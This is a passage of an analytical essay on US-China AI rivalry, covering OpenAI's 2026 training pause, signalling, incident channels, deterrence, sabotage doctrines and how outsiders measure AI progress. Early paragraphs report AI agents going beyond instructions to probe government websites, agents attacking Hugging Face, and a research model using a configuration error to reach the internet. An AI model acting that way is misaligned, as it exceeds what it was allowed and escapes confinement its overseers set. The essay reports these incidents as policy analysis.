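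*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. Hours later, the company announced that it had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also expected to pause again as AI developed.

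OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) in The Straits Times. The company attributed the pause to a different incident, in which a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* in The Tribune, the company said the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on 20 September, before the public announcement.

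| Date | At OpenAI | What the public had heard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Pause begins | Nothing about a pause |
| 25 September | Pause continues | Training has stopped |
| 1 October | Training resumes | Training has stopped |
| 23 October | Training continues | Training resumed three weeks ago |

For 28 days, OpenAI's latest public statement was that training had stopped, but training was running for 22 of those days. OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart, and it may have had good security reasons to wait. But if a government had made the same announcement to reassure a rival, the rival would have felt deceived on 23 October and given less weight to the next announced pause.

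The scope of a pause causes similar trouble. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause it had taken after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The pause applied to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on the latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. In September, OpenAI acknowledged again that the pause had not halted all research. A rival that heard only "pause" could easily assume that all work had stopped and then mistake the remaining work for cheating.

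Even a complete pause is evidence of restraint only if a government that merely wants to look restrained would lose too much by copying it. Suppose, using invented figures, that either kind of government would gain 60 units if its rival relaxed. A restrained government would lose 2 units for each day it paused, and a government set on winning the race would lose 5, because it values the time more. The restrained government would therefore pause for up to 60 ÷ 2 = 30 days, and the racing government for up to 60 ÷ 5 = 12. Both would make an 11-day pause, so a rival would learn nothing from it, but only the restrained government would pause for 20 days. If the racing government could secretly continue half of its work, however, it would lose only 2.5 units a day and could fake a pause for up to 24 days, so a rival could no longer rely on a 20-day pause to tell them apart.

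A company's pause is an even weaker sign of what its government intends. The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI's competitors could also keep training while it stopped. A suspicious official in Beijing would have had little reason to treat OpenAI's caution as American restraint.

### The dialogue with China

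Late on 25 September, the day OpenAI announced its pause, the White House published the results of a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to disclose.

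The two governments even gave different accounts of what they had decided to call AI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), in The Korea Times, reports the White House's announcement that they had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it respected the American wording. The name itself matters little, but a similar difference over the word "incident" could leave one government waiting for a warning that the other didn't think it owed.

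Trump also limited what the talks could mean by saying, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that the American lead is a year or more and that he is "not looking to open it up" to China. He was probably signaling to American voters and companies as much as to Beijing. A government watching a democracy has to decide which of the democracy's many public statements were meant for foreigners, while the wartime enemies Schelling described mostly had to interpret acts.

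Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release through the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

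In one interview, Bessent first said that agreement applied to "any military decisions", then to "major" military actions and operations. The broader version is a limit of "none", like Schelling's "no gas", although a rival would still struggle to tell whether a human had made a decision or merely approved a computer's choice. The narrower version would also require the two governments to agree on which operations count as "major".

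Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent maintained that competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents while competing elsewhere. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, describes the friction over chips as the backdrop to the meeting. Chinese officials had to interpret the chip restrictions and the agreement together.

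The table lists readings that a suspicious rival could defend. They are possibilities, and nothing here shows that Chinese officials hold them.

| Act | Reassuring reading | Readings open to a suspicious rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | A leading developer will slow down for safety | OpenAI cannot control its agents; its new model is alarmingly capable; secret work continues; other American companies are using the time |
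| Talks on AI risks | Washington wants to avoid a disaster | The leader is buying time; the talks are a way to learn about our programme; the president wants a success to show at home |
| Channel for AI incidents | Each side will warn the other of accidents | Washington will pass off an attack as an accident; its questions will reveal what we can detect |
| Exchange of testing methods | Both sides want safer models | They will share old methods and keep the best; our results will show them how far behind we are |
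| Humans in military decisions | Neither side will let a machine start a war | Nobody can check; "major" leaves room for exceptions; the rule ties our hands where automation would help us most |
| New chip restrictions alongside the talks | Competition has limits, and safety is separate | The talks are meant to keep us quiet while the restrictions take effect |

Some of these readings would push a rival in opposite directions. If Beijing took OpenAI's pause as evidence of an alarmingly capable model, it might speed up its own work or consider sabotage. If it decided that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, it might strengthen its own networks and accept talks. A government that pauses to reassure a rival should therefore explain why and expect the rival to look for proof.

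### Making restraint easier to read

The incident channel has an advantage over the hotline in Proud Prophet because Washington and Beijing could use it for years on small matters. Blue and Red used the hotline to explain nuclear strikes in the middle of a war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

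Triolo's lower threshold would produce more warnings and so give each side more chances to check whether the other tells the truth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is honest. An honest rival gives accurate warnings 95 per cent of the time, and a deceitful one 70 per cent, because it tells the truth whenever a lie isn't worth the trouble. After five accurate warnings in a row, the odds of honesty are:

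(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.95 ÷ 0.70)⁵ ≈ 2

So the government now puts the probability that its rival is honest at about two in three. That is a real improvement, but a patient liar could tell the truth about five small accidents in order to be believed about one large attack. The record is stronger evidence of honesty if the warnings were embarrassing or harmful to the sender, because a deceitful government would be less willing to send them. For example, Washington might tell a Chinese hospital, before the hospital noticed, that an American company's agent had entered its network, and hand over the technical details needed to remove it.

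Such candour is risky because the details could reveal a weakness in the company's defences or a method of attack that the receiver could use. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information. But if each government removes everything useful from its warnings, the other will have nothing to check, and the channel will carry the kind of assurance that players ignored in 1983.

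A government could also make a training pause easier to interpret by stating the pause's scope and earliest end date beforehand and promising to notify its rival before training resumes. A promise of notice would have closed the 22-day gap in OpenAI's case with very little burden on the company. Such a promise would not prove that training had stopped, and outside checks have limits even inside one country. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. A foreign government would have less access than these reviewers and more reason to doubt what it was told.

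## Mutual vulnerability and the incentive to strike first

A government that misreads all of its rival's signals still has little reason to attack if it expects the rival to destroy it in return. The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable for decades, meaning that each could do the other unacceptable harm even after being attacked first. Some writers on AI fear that a race to AGI would weaken this restraint. Leaders who thought the winner would dominate permanently might think waiting was more dangerous than attacking.

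### How assured retaliation removes the gain

A nuclear first strike makes sense only if it leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Strategists call the ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. The superpowers protected theirs by spreading their weapons among submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles, so that no single attack could destroy them all.

An attacker would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is:

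0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

At least one weapon would therefore survive about 87 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. These figures assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker who could disable the whole force through one flaw in its command network would have better odds, but could not test the method beforehand without revealing it.

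Secure forces also reassure the side that fears an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. A country whose weapons can survive an attack doesn't have to fire them at the first alarm. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 1990 joint statement in which Washington and Moscow aimed to remove the incentive for a first strike by prioritizing forces that could survive one.

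The Cold War games fit this logic fairly well. Players' most common reason for restraint was fear of retaliation. Players were much less restrained in the RAND mathematicians' game, whose rules rewarded whoever struck first.

### Why a race to AGI may be different

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, often claim that the technology would bring lasting military dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the prospect of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese or Russian official who believed such claims would have reason to see the American project as a threat to national survival.

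Even if the leading country sincerely promises not to abuse its lead, the promise can fail. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, and called this a commitment problem.

Suppose two countries equally share something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking everything and would lose 10 in the fighting, so a war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Both prefer to keep their 50. But suppose one of them expects to build AGI next year, which would raise its chance of winning a war to 90 per cent. A war would then be worth 80 to the leader and nothing to its rival. The leader could demand at least 80 without fighting, leaving the rival at most 20. The rival is therefore better off attacking now, which is worth 40, than waiting.

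Both countries would be better off if they could make the equal split binding. The leader may intend to keep to it, but nothing would hold next year's government to the promise once that government was strong enough to break it.

Nuclear weapons can solve this problem. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, the rival gains nothing by attacking now and the leader would gain nothing by attacking next year, so the rival no longer depends on the leader's promise. The danger returns only if AGI would let the leader destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or shoot them down.

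In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. He argues that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its computers off any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb, while the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. In his view, even a country made far richer and stronger by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to build weapons of mass destruction or to turn a society against itself.

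His argument is strong on whether an attacker could be confident of success. An AI system might calculate that a strike would succeed, but a country's leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested calculation. The argument is weaker on what a frightened rival would believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike were not feasible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a cyberattack might secretly compromise one side's forces. That side would then stand firm in a crisis, confident in a deterrent that its opponent no longer feared.

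Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for a country to race to superintelligence without inviting attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing either. The country might keep its project secret, which is hard because the project requires an enormous building programme. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the race is close and the country may well lose.

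### What nuclear risk adds to the cost of sabotage

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI programme. The leader puts the chance of losing the race at 40 per cent and the harm from losing at 100 units. Sabotage would halve that chance but do 10 units of harm through money spent, agents exposed and relations damaged.

Waiting: 0.4 × 100 = 40

Sabotage: 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30

Sabotage pays. But suppose it also carries a 3 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would cost 1,000 units:

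0.2 × 100 + 10 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 60

Now it is much worse than waiting. Any nuclear risk above 1 per cent is enough to reverse the decision.

| What the leader believes | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage carries no nuclear risk | 40 | 30 | Sabotage |
| Nuclear risk is 0.5 per cent | 40 | 35 | Sabotage |
| Nuclear risk is 3 per cent | 40 | 60 | Wait |
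| Nuclear risk is 3 per cent, and losing the race is as bad as nuclear war | 400 | 240 | Sabotage |
| No nuclear risk, but a rival's lead would fade and cost only 30 | 12 | 16 | Wait |

Nuclear vulnerability can therefore still restrain a leader in an AI race, provided the leader sees how sabotage could end in nuclear war. That link is easy to miss because it runs through several steps. The rival might retaliate with a probability of 50 per cent, the retaliation might lead to shooting with a probability of 30 per cent, and the shooting might become nuclear with a probability of 20 per cent:

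0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

Someone planning to corrupt the software in a data centre may think only about the retaliation, which looks bearable.

Strategists have long worried that confidence in nuclear deterrence makes smaller attacks more tempting, a problem they call the stability-instability paradox. Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to AI. A country would not launch an all-out nuclear attack to stop a rival's AI project, but it might think that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres would lead to a limited war at most. Having these options could make an attack more likely.

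The case in the fourth row is harder to deal with. A leader who thinks that losing the race is as bad as nuclear war would accept a nuclear risk of up to 19 per cent, and better knowledge of how conflicts escalate would do little to restrain them. The belief that the winner takes everything adds more to the danger here than any misjudgement about escalation.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

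The 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that governments will want to sabotage a rival that is pulling ahead, and proposes a way to make that threat useful. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Mazarr describes their plan and the arguments against it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

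Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's vastly more powerful AI would threaten a country's survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost control. Any country that made an aggressive bid to be the only one with superintelligence would therefore have to expect sabotage, which could range from secretly degrading its training runs to destroying its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The proposal also includes controls on the spread of AI chips and capabilities, and investment to keep up with rivals.

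The proposal's strengths are that it does not rely on trust and that it accounts for an incentive Katzke and Futerman identified through a different argument. But it takes its name from nuclear deterrence while reversing how deterrence worked. A Cold War government threatened to attack only after it had been hit, so nothing happened if neither side attacked first. Under MAIM, a government has to attack a country that has not yet attacked anyone.

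Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded to the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr has since restated their main objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
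- A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the strike, which gives everyone a reason to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The objection about targets is the weakest. A government that only wanted to delay a rival's best model might need to damage only a few sites rather than hundreds. But a threat of delay is a weak deterrent, since a government that expected to lose a few weeks might race anyway. The objection about hurrying is more serious. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which still works after the enemy has built more weapons, a threat of sabotage expires when the rival finishes its project.

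MAIM also depends on AI projects staying easy to damage. Every government would want to harden and disperse its own projects, which would weaken its rivals' threat to sabotage them. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which they limited by treaty in 1972 partly to keep both sides vulnerable. Governments relying on MAIM might need a treaty that left their most valuable data centres exposed, which both the United States and China seem very unlikely to sign.

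Game theory gives no strong reason to expect that states would stop at threats. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-round game. Cooperation would bring them the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. The incentive to sabotage grows when Root adds sudden "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other for cheating.

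### Uncontrolled AI as a shared danger

Other writers find reasons for restraint in the technology itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons not to race. An AI system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it if its builders lost control. The system would be decisive only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. A race would also push developers to finish before their safeguards were ready. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded the system could escape democratic checks.

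They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers joint restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. This is more hopeful than Root's one-off game, where each player gains by defecting even if the other holds back. In a trust dilemma, inspections showing that both sides were holding back could be enough to prevent a race.

Which of these games the countries are playing depends on what they think they could win and lose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes it. A simplified version with two equal countries shows how the reasoning works. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If both countries pause and later develop the technology carefully, each has an even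 chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses wins unless it loses control. The joint pause is stable if:

0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C, so C > 2.33

Restraint thus requires each country to think a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Restraint is far easier if the loser would still share in the benefits, because winning then brings less of an advantage. If a safe loss is worth 0.6, for example, C has to exceed only 0.33.

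In this simple version, trust still matters however high C is. If the other country races, the world faces the 15 per cent risk whatever you do, so you may as well race too. The full model adds gaps in capability and doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, and has four kinds of result.

| Result | What the countries do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so costly that racing offers almost nothing |
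| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will exploit it |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader fears catastrophe, while the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, especially if they are level |

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a compatible but more cautious result. Countries may keep racing even after the perceived risks exceed the gains from being first, although cooperation becomes more stable at that point. The model assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about those risks. In practice, one government might fear catastrophe while the other dismissed it, leaving the first with nobody to cooperate with.

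Roussel and colleagues think fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But the model depends on heads of government sharing that fear, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Mutual vulnerability also works differently with AI. The prospect of retaliation deters a nuclear power from attacking, but a rival's runaway AI could harm a government whether or not that government attacked. Fear of a runaway AI is a good reason for a government to be careful with its own project, but it is also a reason to sabotage the rival's, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it to justify sabotage. Shared danger discourages attack only if governments believe that attacking makes loss of control more likely, for example because a rival under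 attack would hide its work and skip safety tests.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever reaches it first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They model it on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI companies, power supplies and networks harder to disable, so that a rival would gain little by attacking them. It would also develop defences against new weapons a rival might build with advanced AI.

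This follows the logic of the second strike more closely than MAIM does. In the commitment problem, the weaker country attacks because it expects to be helpless later, so a country that expects to withstand its rival's lead can wait. In the worked example, reducing the harm of losing from 100 to 30 was enough to make sabotage a bad choice even with no risk of nuclear war.

Mueller had earlier grouped the ways to avert attacks on AGI projects into three: protecting the projects, threatening to retaliate and offering the rival something better. Rideout relies mostly on protection. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, adds the other two through a public commitment not to attack China's AI programme, better intelligence on its progress, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and the ability to retaliate by many means. He admits that promises alone would achieve little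 when trust is so low. Mueller and Mazarr both work at RAND and wrote the critique of MAIM with Rehman, so these proposals are not independent endorsements of resilience.

Rideout has weaknesses too. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be overwhelming will doubt that a country could ride it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country facing a rival with superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors. The strategy also does not change the speed of the race. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees speed as the main danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If he is right, a country well protected against its rival could still suffer an accident of its own making. Sarah Kreps disagrees. She expects miscalculation to be most likely during a long, murky period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could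 be safer.

Protection takes time to build, so a rival that expects American data centres to be out of reach in three years may attack them this year. The weaker country in Fearon's problem attacked early for the same reason. The risk is smaller if the rival is protecting its own programme at the same pace, since then neither side expects to become helpless.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

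All of these positions depend on how large an advantage the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and also broke a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

To illustrate a sudden leap, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace almost overnight. Rendall and colleagues describe how the leap might continue, with AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which do the same in turn.

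The size of the advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast the ability in question is growing. A country six months ahead has about 1.4 times as much of an ability as its rival if the ability doubles every year, four times as much if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three months. A factor of four on that measure is a real advantage, but it is nowhere near enough to find every submarine in an ocean. A lead would therefore be decisive only if progress sped up a great deal and the leader's gains reached its armed forces before the rival could copy them.

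Mazarr expects neither. He thinks superintelligence will come in many steps, unevenly across fields and through several technical approaches. He expects each advantage to take years to become useful, because discoveries will need testing and factories will need building. Other analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to wipe out any lead. History offers some support, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But it had few bombs for much of that time, and an AI system that can be copied might spread through a country's forces faster than bombs did.

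An economic lead could last longer than a military one. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they did with earlier technologies, and only the timing is uncertain. In the second, the leader uses its early gains to hold its rivals back permanently. The second view is more plausible if AI does the research that improves AI, because the leader can then use each advantage to gain the next. But a country that fell behind permanently in economic terms could still have enough nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. It would lose future wealth and influence, which is serious but does not justify risking nuclear war.

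The sudden and total victory that would make an early attack rational thus looks unlikely, mainly because of the nuclear condition. It remains possible, though, and leaders may act on that possibility without waiting for proof. Mazarr finds little sign that they are doing so. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

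### What players did with the belief

In RAND's Two Moonshots sessions, Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Carrying these out would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. How much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so people who defined it differently could disagree about whether to act immediately.

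This fits the worked example, in which sabotage becomes attractive when losing would be worse. But the belief may not have caused the advice, since people who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in a decisive lead.

Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise favoured sabotage. In the scenario, which comes close to the commitment problem, China's lead was already closing off American access to Chinese networks. Each side can normally spy on and damage the other's networks, but here the United States was losing that ability while its own networks might stay exposed. It was also losing its means of sabotage, which gave it a reason to act before the option weakened further.

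Closing the networks would have left China's nuclear forces as dangerous as before. Players who recommended sabotage may have judged the nuclear risk to be tiny, or they may have thought about computers and not considered nuclear weapons. A briefing on escalation could change the minds of players who had overlooked the risk, but probably not of those who had weighed it. To distinguish between these explanations, organisers could ask half of the groups to estimate the chance of nuclear war before they choose and the other half afterwards. If the first half recommended sabotage much less often, many players had probably not been thinking about nuclear war.

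## What each side can see: armies and AI progress

A leader tempted to attack before a rival pulls ahead has to judge how far along the rival is. Cold War governments judged this largely by watching armies. Troops, ships and aircraft are large and take days or weeks to move, so other governments usually notice when they do. AI progress is partly visible too, because training a leading model requires enormous data centres. But much of what makes one model better than another is software, which a spy can copy onto a few storage drives.

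### Armies as warning and as message

Intelligence analysts try to avoid surprise by agreeing on warning indicators, which are signs they expect to see if a rival is preparing for war but rarely at other times. Examples include reservists reporting for duty, trains carrying tanks towards the border, and bombers moving to forward bases.

In a free-form game, Control decided which of these signs each team saw. It could hardly rule that nobody had noticed an army on the move, so teams used large movements to show what they intended. In SIGMA II-64, for example, one Chinese division moved into North Vietnam and three more went on alert. Blue could see that China might fight and that most of the force was still at home.

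A government can use visible forces to show restraint in the same way. It can leave its reserves at home or pull a division back, and its rival can check that it has done so. Mobilising also takes workers away from their jobs, so a government is unlikely to do it often as a bluff.

It is easier to see an army move than to know why it is moving. Records published by the National Security Archive show how the KGB looked for preparations in Britain for "RYaN", its code name for a Western nuclear missile attack. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. A report by an American intelligence advisory board, later obtained by the National Security Archive, concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The CIA had played down the danger in 1984.

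### A year of hidden preparation

Proud Prophet, played five months before Able Archer, suggests that armies may not be easy to observe. Specialists on the Red team devised a deception plan that might have hidden from Blue 12 to 14 months of preparation for war.

Red's training exercise was sensible cover for its mobilisation, because exercises happen regularly and involve many of the same movements. A defender that responds to every exercise will exhaust its own troops and may alarm a neighbour that was only training. An attacker can also spread its purchases of fuel and ammunition over a year so that no single month looks unusual.

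The finding is a judgement about what a plan might have achieved, and it probably overstates the plan's effectiveness. In a game, Blue knows only what Control tells it, while a real government has satellites, intercepted messages and agents, and one careless unit could expose the preparations. Because the organisers' findings are censored, outsiders cannot check how they arrived at 12 to 14 months.

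Even a perfect deception of this kind would hide little besides Red's intentions. Blue would still know roughly how many divisions and missiles Red had, because Red had built them over decades. In an AI crisis, a rival's strength may be as uncertain as its intentions, and a year of hidden progress could change that strength greatly. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every 89 days, as METR found it had since 2024, it will grow about 17-fold in a year.

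### What an outsider can measure

The table runs from the parts of an AI programme that outsiders can see best to those they can hardly see at all.

| Part of the programme | How an outsider can observe it | What the outsider still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits, company announcements | Small or disguised sites |
| Power | Cooling equipment, grid connections | How much of the capacity is in use, and for what |
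| Chips | Sales records, company disclosures | Smuggled chips, and who is using them |
| Published models | Anyone can test them | Better models that the developer has kept back |
| Algorithms | Scientific papers, staff who change jobs | Unpublished methods |
| Model weights | Espionage | Nearly everything, including whether someone has stolen a copy |
| Unreleased systems | What the developer chooses to disclose, or espionage | Nearly everything |

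Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, shows how much a group can learn about the top rows without its own spy satellites. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then study commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures. If they know the number and type of chips at a site, they can calculate the power the chips need. Otherwise, they make a less reliable estimate from the visible cooling equipment.

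Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the results. An estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. The last column applies that margin to three American sites and one Chinese site. The power figure for the Chinese site comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Data centre | Estimated computing power supply, November 2026 | Range |
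|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 121–238 MW |

The ranges for the three American sites overlap, so their order could be wrong, but the Chinese site is clearly much smaller. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

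An analyst who estimates a site's computing capacity from its power supply can still be misled. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power supply but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, so comparing the two by power alone would overstate Horinger's relative capacity by a factor of about two and a half. The relationship between power and computing also changes over time. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven.

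Coverage is also incomplete, as the 86 sites Epoch AI tracks have an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. Only three of them are in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data and attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. Small sites are particularly hard to find, yet ten 90-megawatt sites would together have nearly as much power as Colossus 2.

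Outsiders also struggle to tell what the chips are used for, because a data centre can train a model, run one to answer customers' questions, or do both at once. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate of the country's stock of AI chips, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses them without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would make suppliers identify their customers.

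These limits affect restraint as well as warning. A government could stop building a data centre, and its rival could keep confirming this from satellite images. But halting a site due to open in 2028 would not change what a country can do in a crisis in 2026. Turning off the chips in an existing site would have an effect sooner. A rival might detect that from a drop in the heat the site gives off, but it could not tell whether the developer had moved the work elsewhere.

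### What better methods can hide

Outsiders can measure how well a released model performs difficult tasks, which shows the least its developer can do, but the developer may have a better model in its laboratory. OpenAI warned about the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra weeks before releasing it, but could have chosen not to warn anyone.

Algorithms, which here include all the methods for training and running a model, are harder to judge. Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less computing. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (December 2025), an AI safety organisation, have studied how fast the amount needed falls. Estimates of the computing needed after a year of progress range from about a third of the original amount to about a sixtieth. Part of the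 disagreement may come from different definitions of progress, but an intelligence agency would still have to choose a figure.

That choice can overwhelm everything the satellites show. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger. Suppose the developers at Horinger had secret methods that put them ahead of everyone else. The lead they would need to make up for their weaker site is:

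log 14 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.4 years, if efficiency improves 3 times a year

log 14 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.64 years, or just under eight months, if it improves 60 times a year

AI researchers often change employers, so a secret lead of 2.4 years is hard to believe, though one of eight months is much more plausible. Nothing suggests that Huawei has such methods, but an analyst in Washington could not rule them out by counting cooling units.

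Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A country that stole a leading model's weights could therefore have a system that its own data centres could never have trained, and its rivals would see no change in those buildings.

Armies have hidden qualities too, such as morale and training. But analysts have seen tanks fight in many wars and know roughly what a thousand of them can do. Nobody has comparable experience to judge how much AI progress a developer can make with a thousand megawatts of computing power and methods that outsiders have never seen.

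### How much a sign is worth

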